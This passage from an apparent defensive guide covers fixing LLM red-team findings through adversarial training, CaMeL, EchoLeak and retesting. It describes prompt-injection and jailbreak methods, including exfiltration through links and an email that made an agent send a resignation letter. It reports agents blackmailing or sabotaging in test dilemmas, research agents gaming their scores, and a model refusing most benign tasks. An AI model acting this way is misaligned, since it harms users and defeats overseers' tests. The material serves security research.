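A filter leaves the model behind it unchanged, so an attack that gets past the filter can exploit the same weakness as before. Developers can also change the model itself through adversarial training, which means training it further on attacks paired with the responses it should have given. The bank rents its model, so it would have to ask the developer to do this. The developer would want the model to follow the rule in the system prompt however a user words the request. It would not want to teach the model never to recommend a fund, since another customer may run a licensed advice service.

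One round of adversarial training goes roughly as follows.

1. Collect attacks. The developer gathers findings from red teams and users, checks which ones still work, and generates variants, much as it would for a filter.
2. Write the desired responses. For the bank's finding, a good response explains how index funds work and declines to pick one. For a prompt injection, a refusal would usually be wrong. If the user asked for a summary of an email, the model should write the summary and ignore the instruction hidden in the email.
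3. Mix in ordinary data. The developer adds everyday conversations, so that the model keeps its other skills, and, as with a filter, harmless requests that resemble the attacks.
4. Fine-tune. The simplest method raises the probability of each desired response. Preference training instead shows the model a good and a bad response to the same message, and widens the gap between their probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and the training rewards the good ones.
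5. Attack again. The red team attacks the new version, and whatever works goes into the next round.

### The objective and its weak point

In mathematical terms, adversarial training looks for the weights that do best against the worst attack:

min_θ Σᵢ max_{a∈A} L(θ, a(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, xᵢ for the *i*th request in the training data, and yᵢ for the desired response to it. An attack *a* rewrites the request or adds something to it, and *A* is the set of attacks the defender considers. The loss *L* is large when the model is unlikely to give the desired response. It is usually the negative logarithm of that response's probability, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. The "max" picks the most damaging attack on each request, Σ adds up the resulting losses, and the "min" adjusts the weights to make that total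 as small as possible. Every adjustment can change which attack is worst, so in principle the developer has to keep searching for attacks throughout training.

The method comes from image recognition, where a defender can define *A* exactly, for example as every version of a photograph in which no pixel changes by more than a small fixed amount. Language has no such definition, because adding the word "not" can reverse a request's meaning, while translating the request into Welsh changes every word but keeps the meaning. Nobody can list every message that asks for a fund recommendation, so developers use a list of known attacks, or programs that generate more of them. Training then prepares the model for those attacks, but an attacker can use others.

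Searching for attacks is also slow, because software cannot change a word by a tiny amount as it can a pixel. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that one well-known automatic method takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each, to find a single 20-token suffix, or 256,000 queries in total. The paper also notes that in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks prepared in advance quickly failed against new ones. Training gave meaningful protection only when it searched for attacks as it went along, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

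### Phi-3, Gemini and Atlas

Microsoft's Phi-3 models are an early example of training in rounds. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes an independent red team that played two kinds of user, one who simply asks for harmful content and one who tries public jailbreaks and simple encodings. The training team built new data from the red team's reports and mixed it with ordinary data in both the supervised and preference stages. It trained several candidate models this way and sent the red team only those that did well on automatic tests.

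After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful responses, on average, to a set of the red team's prompts. Attacks from outside this red team would probably have succeeded more often, since the team's findings had shaped the training data. When Microsoft later tested Phi-3.5-MoE in four languages, the model refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks, but a role-play spread over several turns still worked in every language, including English.

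Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes prompt injections designed to make Gemini send a user's private information to an attacker while it handles the user's email or calendar. The attacker could find a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 for under $10.

To train Gemini 2.5, the team first wrote a wide range of realistic conversations in which the model used tools. It then ran automatic attacks to produce thousands of successful injections and inserted them into the conversations. To get the desired responses, it added a warning against revealing private information, let the model answer again, and kept the answers that did what the user had asked. A separate check removed any answer that still followed the attacker's instructions. Because the model wrote the responses itself,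 they stayed close to its normal style, which reduced the risk that training would make it worse at other things. The team left the warning out of the finished training examples so that the model had to learn to behave well without it.

The team then ran adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence they face. The training data had included attacks that misused the email tool but none that misused the calendar tool.

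| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (natural language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (natural language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (strings of random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate across these tests fell from about 89% to 42%. The training nearly eliminated attacks made of random tokens, but the best natural-language attack still almost always worked on the unfamiliar tool. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than its predecessor. Shi and colleagues think this probably helped the natural-language attacks, since a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following malicious ones.

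Before running the adaptive attacks, the team tried 1,799 prompts containing injections it had developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. A blue team that retested only with the attacks in the original report would have missed most of what the adaptive attacks found and thought the problem mostly solved.

Adding the warning back to the retrained model cut TAP's success rate on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had cut it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so in this case a one-paragraph warning helped far more than retraining. But a warning against revealing private information also interferes when the user wants the model to share some, and Shi and colleagues suspect it would work less well against attacks that need several steps. They conclude that adversarial training is necessary but not sufficient.

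In December 2025 OpenAI went further in automating the search for attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an LLM that the company trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. The agent can click and type on the user's behalf. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection and tries again several times before settling on a final version. This record gives it an advantage over outsiders, who cannot see the agent's reasoning.

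In one of its successes, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model, prioritizing attacks that the current version failed to resist, and released it to all Atlas users. It also used records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model.

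An attacker that keeps learning comes closer to the "max" in the objective than a fixed list of attacks does, though it can still miss some strategies. OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the update. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. OpenAI's method looks better than Google's, but there is much less evidence that it worked.

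### Does the lesson carry over?

Some of the best evidence on whether training carries over to new situations comes from research on models that misbehave without being jailbroken. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's model Claude, working as an agent, could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

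The obvious fix, tried first, was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas like those in the test, with responses in which the assistant behaved well. This only reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. Training on new responses in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, or 1% with nearly three times as much data. The last approach used conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These hardly resembled the test, since Claude itself had no decision to make, but 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas.

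Training on test-like cases also failed to improve results on separate automated audits for many kinds of misbehaviour, though training on the advice data did improve them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on a test also makes it a poor warning sign, because a good score is then only weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

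Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, and Kutasov and colleagues think this left a gap when the model worked as an agent. Adding tool descriptions to chat-based training examples helped close it, even though the tools were irrelevant to the requests. A developer retraining a model on a jailbreak could do something similar by varying the attack's setting as well as its wording.

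Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training makes sense for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak. But it may be hard to tell whether a problem is narrow. If the bank's model breaks the investment rule only when a customer uses one odd phrase, the developer can train on that phrase. If the model drops any rule in a system prompt as soon as a user rewords the request, training on investment questions would hide the problem only on the questions the bank checks. To find out which is happening, the developer could write a few unrelated rules, such as one against discussing a competitor's products, and try the same rewording on each.

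Fixing a model's behaviour on a known test can also leave other problems in place. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, a follow-up study on the company's alignment blog covered a broader range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

### Letting AI agents design the fix

Much of the work in a round of training is trial and error, which AI agents can now do. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a system that starts from one example of bad behaviour. An agent guesses why the request triggered that behaviour, writes variations on the guess, and tests them on the model. It makes about 50 guesses, each yielding 20 harmful requests and 20 harmless counterparts, and sets aside some of the most unusual guesses for the final test. It then tries different mixtures of training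 data and settings, and learns from each result.

The system reduced failures on three problems, including jailbreaks that combine several simple tricks in one message. After a simpler method, which generated many examples at once and kept the worst, those jailbreaks still worked 12.7% of the time on the final test, well above the 5% limit Zhang and colleagues set. On sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, the retrained model failed 5.3% of the time on the system's own final test. On another research group's sycophancy test, its failure rate was 42%, down from 68%. The tests differ, but the gap is a good reason to check a fix with examples that somebody else wrote.

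Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents more freedom. Their study also went beyond attacks, covering ten problems that included jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and social bias. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, invented training methods, and tried them on a small open-weight model for up to 48 hours. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could read each other's results but could not copy answers from a stronger model.

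The scoring made it hard to succeed by fixing only one form of a problem. The jailbreak score, for example, combined tests of three kinds of attack: a suffix, a role-play and a rewording. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests but did nothing for the third would score zero. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on a single test instead, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

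For all ten problems, the agents' best method also improved results on a test they had never seen, and it still worked on a larger model. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed fixes for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20%.

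The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. But the ability to make that many attempts is much of the agents' value. At the study's estimate of $4 an hour for each agent, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, plus the cost of computing for training. One researcher at $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

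A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In ten cases, the agent built training data that imitated the test. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A company that used such agents on its own findings would need a test that the agents could not access.

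In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet could change the model only by writing training data, and it had to reject any fix that made the model refuse more harmless requests. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The score covers only the same ten problems.

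All of this depends on measuring the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research has no such measure, so agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither they nor the people checking it would notice. Fixing a jailbreak is an easier case because the developer can count how often the jailbreak works. But a newly reported jailbreak has no standard test, so someone has to build one before the agents can start. A reasonable first step would be to expand a single example into a set of requests, as A3 does.

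### Training the model's internal activity

Because nobody can list all the ways to word an attack, some researchers have tried training on the model's internal activations instead. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that many different attacks lead to the same harmful answer, and that the model's activations should be similar each time it writes that answer. If training disrupts those activations, the wording of the attack should not matter.

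Their method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. On harmful text, the training pushes the two models' activations apart until they are at right angles, which usually makes the new model break off or produce nonsense. On harmless text, it keeps the activations as close together as possible. The first goal dominates early in training, but the second gains weight as training continues.

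On the small open-weight model Mistral 7B, this method cut the average success rate across ten tests, nine of them attacks, from 76.7% to 9.8%, with almost no loss of general ability. An adversarially trained version of the same model averaged 31.7%. The tests included attacks not used in training, so the results seemed to support the reasoning behind the method.

The following month, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against circuit breakers after a few changes to an existing attack. That attack altered the numbers that represent the input, which requires access to the weights, so a customer using a model through an API could not copy it. But in 2025 Nasr and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the Gemini study, reached 100% with ordinary text. Their adaptive attack also succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign,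 a model trained to resist prompt injections, which had let through only 2% of a standard set of attacks.

Latent adversarial training keeps the min-max objective but attacks the model's activations instead of its input. During training, software adds a small disturbance to the activations, chosen to push the model toward a harmful answer, and the model learns to refuse anyway. Activations are numbers that can change smoothly, so the worst disturbance is much easier to find than the worst sentence. The defender can also define the set of allowed disturbances precisely by limiting their size. However, a real jailbreak may change the activations in a way that this set doesn't include.

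Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested training on activations with Llama 3 8B. Attacks that write the start of the model's answer for it succeeded 6.8% of the time after the training, down from 48.8%, and optimised suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time, down from 19.7%. On the older Llama 2, the method took about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, while a method that searched for attacks in words took more than 6,500 times as much. The team could still jailbreak its Llama 3 model by hand, though it found this relatively difficult. Training on activations may be a good way to get more protection for the same money, but the example of circuit breakers is a reason not to trust the first set of results.

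### What retraining costs

Users notice over-refusal first. On a public test that includes harmless prompts chosen to provoke needless refusals, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of harmful prompts and 26.4% of harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused fewer of both, at 79% and 12.4%. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* describes this as a trade-off, which some models handle much better than others. Meta's Llama 3 8B refused 81.5% of harmful prompts and only 2.4% of harmless ones.

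Retraining can also damage abilities unrelated to safety. The adversarially trained Mistral model scored 6.00 out of 10 on a test of conversation, down from 7.60. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with settings that had suited another model, its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 46% to 12%, not much better than guessing. To prevent this, their agent had to fill 85% of the training mix with ordinary data, which left little room for the fix.

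Shi and colleagues dispute that such losses are inevitable. Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard when it launched, even though its training had included the injection data. One likely reason is that Google added the data to the model's main training instead of correcting a finished model. Zhang and colleagues recommend the same approach.

Following that advice slows the fix, because the developer has to wait for its next major training run. Even a smaller update needs thorough testing, since fixing one problem can worsen another, as Chen and colleagues point out. Every company that uses the model then has to test its own product again. OpenAI could move faster with Atlas because it controlled both the model and the browser. The bank has promised itself a fix within a week, so for now it will have to rely on its filter and system prompt and treat retraining as a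 later improvement.

### Weights that people have already downloaded

A developer cannot replace the copies of an open-weight model that people already have. Microsoft published the weights of its Phi models. When its red team found that role-play attacks still worked on Phi-3.5-MoE, a better version could therefore help only people who installed it, and someone who wanted harmful answers would keep the old copy.

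Retraining before release offers limited protection, since anyone who holds the weights can train the model again. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. Some developers have therefore tried unlearning, which is training meant to erase particular knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) warns that a modest amount of fine-tuning on a small dataset may bring that knowledge back.

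Another option is to leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so there is less to recover. But much of the biology that could help someone modify a pathogen also helps people develop vaccines, and a model may work out some of what was left out from what remains. A user can also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt or through further training. A serious finding about an open-weight model is therefore most useful before release, while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

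## Limiting the damage when an attack succeeds

Filters and retraining are both meant to stop attacks from fooling the model, but some attacks get past both. Even after Google retrained Gemini against prompt injection, the best attack on its calendar task succeeded about 95% of the time. A blue team can also limit what a fooled model can do. If the model follows a hidden instruction to send a file to a stranger but has no tool for sending files, the attack fails.

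Suppose an office worker has an AI assistant that can read her email, search her files and send messages. She asks it to summarise the morning's email. One message from outside the company contains hidden instructions to send her contract files to an unfamiliar address. The assistant sends the files, then writes an ordinary summary. The theft required the assistant to read a stranger's text, open private files and send data out of the company, so removing any one of those abilities would have prevented it.

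### Changes to the email assistant

The simplest change is to narrow the assistant's permissions. David C passes on the rule that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger may not send email from the worker's account, so the assistant should not be able to either while it is reading a stranger's email. It can still summarize the email for her. But she may also want it to answer an outside email using information from her recent messages, a task considered in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). The assistant would need to read the outside email, read her messages and send a reply, so under the rule she would have to do part of the task herself. Restrictions also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which isolates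 tools to limit the harm they can do, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

The assistant could instead commit to a list of actions before it opens any email. A plan for writing a summary has no sending step, and hidden text cannot add one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness this way, since strangers' messages should rarely decide which actions it takes. Hidden text can still affect the details of an action already in the plan. If the worker asks for a reply to the attacker's email, the plan includes searching her messages and sending the attacker a reply, so the hidden text may influence what the assistant searches for and what it puts in the reply.

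Even without the email tool, the assistant could leak stolen data by putting it into the web address of a link or an image. The data would leave when the worker clicked the link or her software loaded the image. Blocking outbound links and requests prevents this. In February 2026, OpenAI added an optional setting of this kind to ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presents as a protection for higher-risk users. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* explains that the setting limits outbound requests, which also restricts some useful features. Web browsing is one of them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). This kind of setting would make the worker's files safer, but a hidden instruction could still make the assistant leave an urgent message out of her summary.

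She could also approve each email before the assistant sends it. She would probably notice a message to a stranger with her contracts attached. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this a fairly light burden on a desktop computer but a much heavier one by voice. If she skipped approval for messages to colleagues, her files would stay inside the company, but the assistant could still email a colleague in her name and ask him to ignore a security alert. Even a careful reader could miss data that the assistant had hidden in a message.

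### Users who click through

People who see many confirmation prompts tend to stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. A comparison reported by Hyrax, a software blog, provides better evidence. Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while a classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

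In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default on several of its plans. The company has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, since it reports that business users of the feature submit about 25% more code changes. The classifier in the comparison also missed 116 dangerous commands, so relying on it alone for irreversible actions would be unwise.

Confirmations are probably still worth having if they are rare and concern real decisions. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they read when there is something to decide. The email assistant could search files and draft replies without asking, then ask once before sending a file to a new outside address. The prompt should show the address and the file name, because a question like "Allow this action?" gives the worker nothing to check.

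### CaMeL

A fixed plan protects the choice of actions but not the data used in them. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning) in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) to try to protect both. CaMeL extends a design that Willison published in 2023, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In that earlier design, a privileged model reads the user's request and plans the work without seeing untrusted text, while a quarantined model with no tools reads that text.

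Suppose the worker says, "Send Priya the file she asked for in yesterday's thread." The privileged model writes a short program:

```
thread  = find_email("yesterday's thread with Priya")
name    = quarantined_model("Which file did Priya want?", thread)
address = quarantined_model("What is Priya's address?", thread)
file    = fetch_file(name)
send_email(address, file)
```

It writes this from the request alone, before any software opens the thread, so hidden text in the thread cannot add a step. But the hidden text can make the quarantined model give a stranger's address as Priya's, and the last line would then send the file to the stranger. Willison's original design had this flaw.

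CaMeL's answer is to attach tags, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. A special interpreter runs the program and passes the tags along, so *address* carries a tag for the thread because the quarantined model took it from there. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks a policy written in ordinary code. A policy for this example might be:

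allow send_email(*address*, *file*) only if *address* ∈ readers(*file*)

If only the worker's colleagues may read the file, a stranger's address fails the check, and the interpreter can block the email or ask her to approve it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that such a policy works even when the address came from injected text. The attacker's wording doesn't matter at this point because no model decides whether to send the file. That is a big advantage over a filter. Willison argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security because an attacker will look for the other 1%.

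### What CaMeL costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on two sets of tasks, one about industrial equipment and the other about office work, banking and travel. They split each task among several agents, put CaMeL on every agent, and left the data policies off. Each cell shows the result without CaMeL, then with it.

| Model | Industrial tasks completed | Office, banking and travel tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
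|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 82.1% | 86.6% → 73.2% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% → 67.0% | 69.1% → 53.6% | 1.5% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% → 64.3% | 78.4% → 38.1% | 36.1% → 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% → 55.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% | 24.6% → 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% → 20.5% | 27.8% → 13.4% | 2.1% → 0% |

Most of the lost tasks failed because the program could not adapt. If Priya wrote that the file she wanted was attached to an older message, an ordinary agent would find that message, but a CaMeL agent could do so only if its program already allowed for it. Stronger models generally lost less, perhaps because they write programs that cover more situations. Fable 5's scores on the second set are low partly because it refused over half of those tasks even when there was no attack. Excluding the refused tasks, its score fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

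In this test, CaMeL reduced the useful work GPT-5.5 completed and brought no measured security gain, because the model resisted every attack without it. But these were standard attacks that had not been adapted to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model they targeted. The best reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is that its protection does not depend on the model continuing to resist attacks.

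CaMeL probably loses more usefulness than the table shows, because its policies were off. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching them on halved CaMeL's usefulness on a set of banking tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. Both comparisons come from researchers proposing alternatives, and adapting someone else's software can make it perform worse. Even so, CaMeL looks like a poor choice for a general-purpose assistant for now. It looks more promising for something like the bank's assistant, which has only a few tools and does similar jobs every day, so the bank could write good policies and test them thoroughly.

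### Attacks that CaMeL does not cover

CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy, so it would not fix the bank's original finding, where the customer who rewords a request for a fund recommendation is the user. It also fails to protect a worker who unknowingly pastes an attacker's text into her own request.

Hidden text can still corrupt what the quarantined model writes. If the worker asks for a summary of a supplier's email, the summary may give a false account number, and she may pay the wrong person even though no tool has done anything forbidden.

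Another *SoK* survey, on jailbreaks and AI agents, points out that several permitted actions can also do harm together. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they cannot naturally express a rule such as "close every security ticket that you open". CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before it runs. If some path through the program would break a rule, the software describes that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program.

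The tracking itself has gaps. Garby and colleagues show that a program can reveal a secret by what it leaves unchanged. For example, if a program clears a marker only when an account balance is low, a marker that is still set shows that the balance is high. CaMeL treats that marker as public because the program never touched it. Their alternative has a computer-checked proof that its tracking covers such cases.

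When a company uses several agents, an agent protected by CaMeL can copy untrusted text into its instructions to the next agent, which then treats the text as a trusted request. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the table worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, which cut successful attacks to zero. On the industrial tasks, the change lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

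Somebody also has to write the policies, and Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about any system that expects ordinary users to write them.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security start-up Aim Security reported to Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak a company's private data without the victim clicking anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said its researchers had spent about three months working out how Copilot operated (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

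*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that got around three of Copilot's defences: a classifier that looked for injections, a filter that removed outside links from replies, and a list of approved sites from which the software could load content. The list failed because one approved service would pass requests on to other sites, so a blue team that maintains such a list should check what each service on it can do.

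Microsoft handled the report much like an ordinary software vulnerability. Its Security Response Center investigated while Aim kept the details private. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found related problems in May, then deployed a fuller fix on its own servers that month. On 11 June the flaw received an entry, CVE-2025-32711, in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that the entry lists it as critical, with a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

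Gruss said the whole process took five months, which he called very slow for a flaw like this. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since Aim and Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, which protected every customer at once, with nothing to install. But customers had no version number to check, so they had to trust Microsoft that the fix worked.

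Changes made after the report removed risky links and images from incoming messages, and Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep outside email away from Copilot in some situations. These changes close off routes for stolen data, but Copilot still mixes instructions with data, which Gruss considers the underlying design flaw. EchoLeak therefore suggests that a company can take an injection finding through the usual steps of reporting, repair and disclosure, but that completing them does not eliminate prompt injection.

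### Watching accounts over time

When the attacker is the user, a defender can also act on the account. Real-time filters must judge each message immediately, but software that reviews stored conversations can take longer and read far more. It may detect that a customer has tried thirty versions of the same forbidden question, or that several accounts sent the same unusual wording on one afternoon. This happens after the model has answered, so, like rapid response, it suits harms that build up slowly.

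Suspending every account that gets three blocks in a day would mostly punish experts if a filter's mistakes were concentrated on them. In the earlier example, a developer's filter wrongly blocked 10,000 of 10 million harmless requests a day. Suppose the 10 million came from 500,000 people who sent 20 each. If the mistakes fell on users at random, only about one innocent person every two days would get three or more blocks in a day. But if half of the mistakes fell on 5,000 chemists and security researchers, each of their requests would have a 5% chance of being wrongly blocked, and about 380 of these experts would get three or more blocks every day.

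It is better to use the count to choose which accounts a person should review. The reviewer can warn the user, limit some features or suspend the account, and users should have a quick way to appeal. Suspension works poorly when an attacker can open a new account in two minutes. Identity checks make new accounts harder for an attacker to open, but some honest users will object to showing a passport to use a chatbot. The bank has already verified its customers' identities, so suspension is more effective there.

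Keeping conversations for review intrudes on privacy, and the records may include medical questions or other people's emails. A company can reduce the intrusion by having software screen the conversations first, showing staff only the flagged ones, and deleting the rest after a fixed period. It can often record less, too. A log of which file went to which address would be enough to catch the email assistant's theft, without the text of any message. Separation can also help with privacy. Willison points out that CaMeL's quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's computer, in which case the company that supplies the privileged model never sees the user's emails.

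### Different access for different people

Some findings concern abilities that professionals need but that other people could use to do harm. A developer can withhold such an ability from the public and offer it to people it has vetted, such as penetration testers who can show that they work for a security firm. Companies do something similar on a smaller scale with role-based access, which gives each employee only the features their job requires.

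Vetting favours people with a recognised employer. An independent researcher or a student may have equally good reasons for requesting access but no institution to vouch for them, and they are often the ones who report jailbreaks. The developer could accept other evidence, such as earlier vulnerability reports or a reference from a vetted researcher, and promise a decision within a fixed time. It could also grant access in stages and watch new accounts more closely. Some deserving people would still have to wait. A vetted account is also worth more to a thief, so it needs a stronger login than an ordinary account.

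For everyone else, the developer can pass a blocked request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. This gives honest users some help and limits attackers to what the weaker model can provide. It makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's knowledge or abilities. It would not help the bank, since a weaker model can recommend a fund too. It could even make prompt injection worse. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against the older GPT-4.1 when it had no CaMeL protection, while none succeeded against GPT-5.5.

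The last resort is to switch something off. If the finding depends on one tool, disabling that tool is usually enough, and the email assistant would still be useful for a week without the ability to send attachments. Withdrawing a whole model stops every attack on it but also takes it away from everyone who has built a product on it, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in 2026 (a later section covers the case). The bank should decide in advance who may switch off its assistant at night and where customers will go instead. It should also test the switch in advance, in case it works on the website but not in the mobile app.

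## Testing whether a fix holds

By the end of its week, the bank has reworded the system prompt and trained a filter on the tester's attack and its variants. Checking thoroughly whether the fix works takes a five-part retest, not just a few reruns of the tester's message.

| Check | What the bank runs | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | The tester's exact conversation, hundreds of times | This wording now rarely works | Every other wording |
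| Unseen variants | Rewordings, translations and role-plays that nobody used to build the fix | The fix covers close relatives of the attack | New strategies |
| Adaptive attacks | People and programs that know about the fix and try to beat it | These attackers failed with the time and money they had | Better or more patient attackers |
| Harmless look-alikes | Savings questions that resemble the attack | The fix leaves these questions alone | Harmless questions nobody thought to include |
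| Ordinary ability | Everyday jobs, such as looking up a balance | No large loss on these jobs | Small losses, and jobs outside the test |

An assistant that refused every message would pass all the attack checks, so the bank also needs the look-alikes and the everyday jobs.

### How many tries are enough

Suppose the blue team sends the original message 300 times and the assistant never recommends a fund. The attack might still work occasionally. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of seeing no success in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

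(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So *np* ≈ 3, and the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 tries, the bound is about 1%.

The assistant gets about 100 such requests a day, so a 1% success rate would mean one unauthorised recommendation a day, down from 15. To limit these to one a month, the bank would need a rate below about 1 in 3,000, and 9,000 tries without a success to support it. The bank could afford that many short chat messages, but probably not 9,000 hour-long agent runs.

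A persistent attacker benefits from the same arithmetic. An attack that works 1% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. In 300 tries, the probability is 95%. A 99% block rate, like the one reported in June 2026 and covered in the next section, may therefore not stop somebody who can run a script for a few hours, which matters little for fund tips but a great deal for weapons instructions.

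### Why real tries are not independent

These formulas assume that each try is independent. But if the bank runs its assistant at a temperature of zero, the replies to one message will be nearly identical, and 300 runs will reveal little more than one. Rewording the message helps only if the new versions differ substantially. All 300 versions might fail because the filter detects a phrase they share, and an attacker who left out that phrase would get through.

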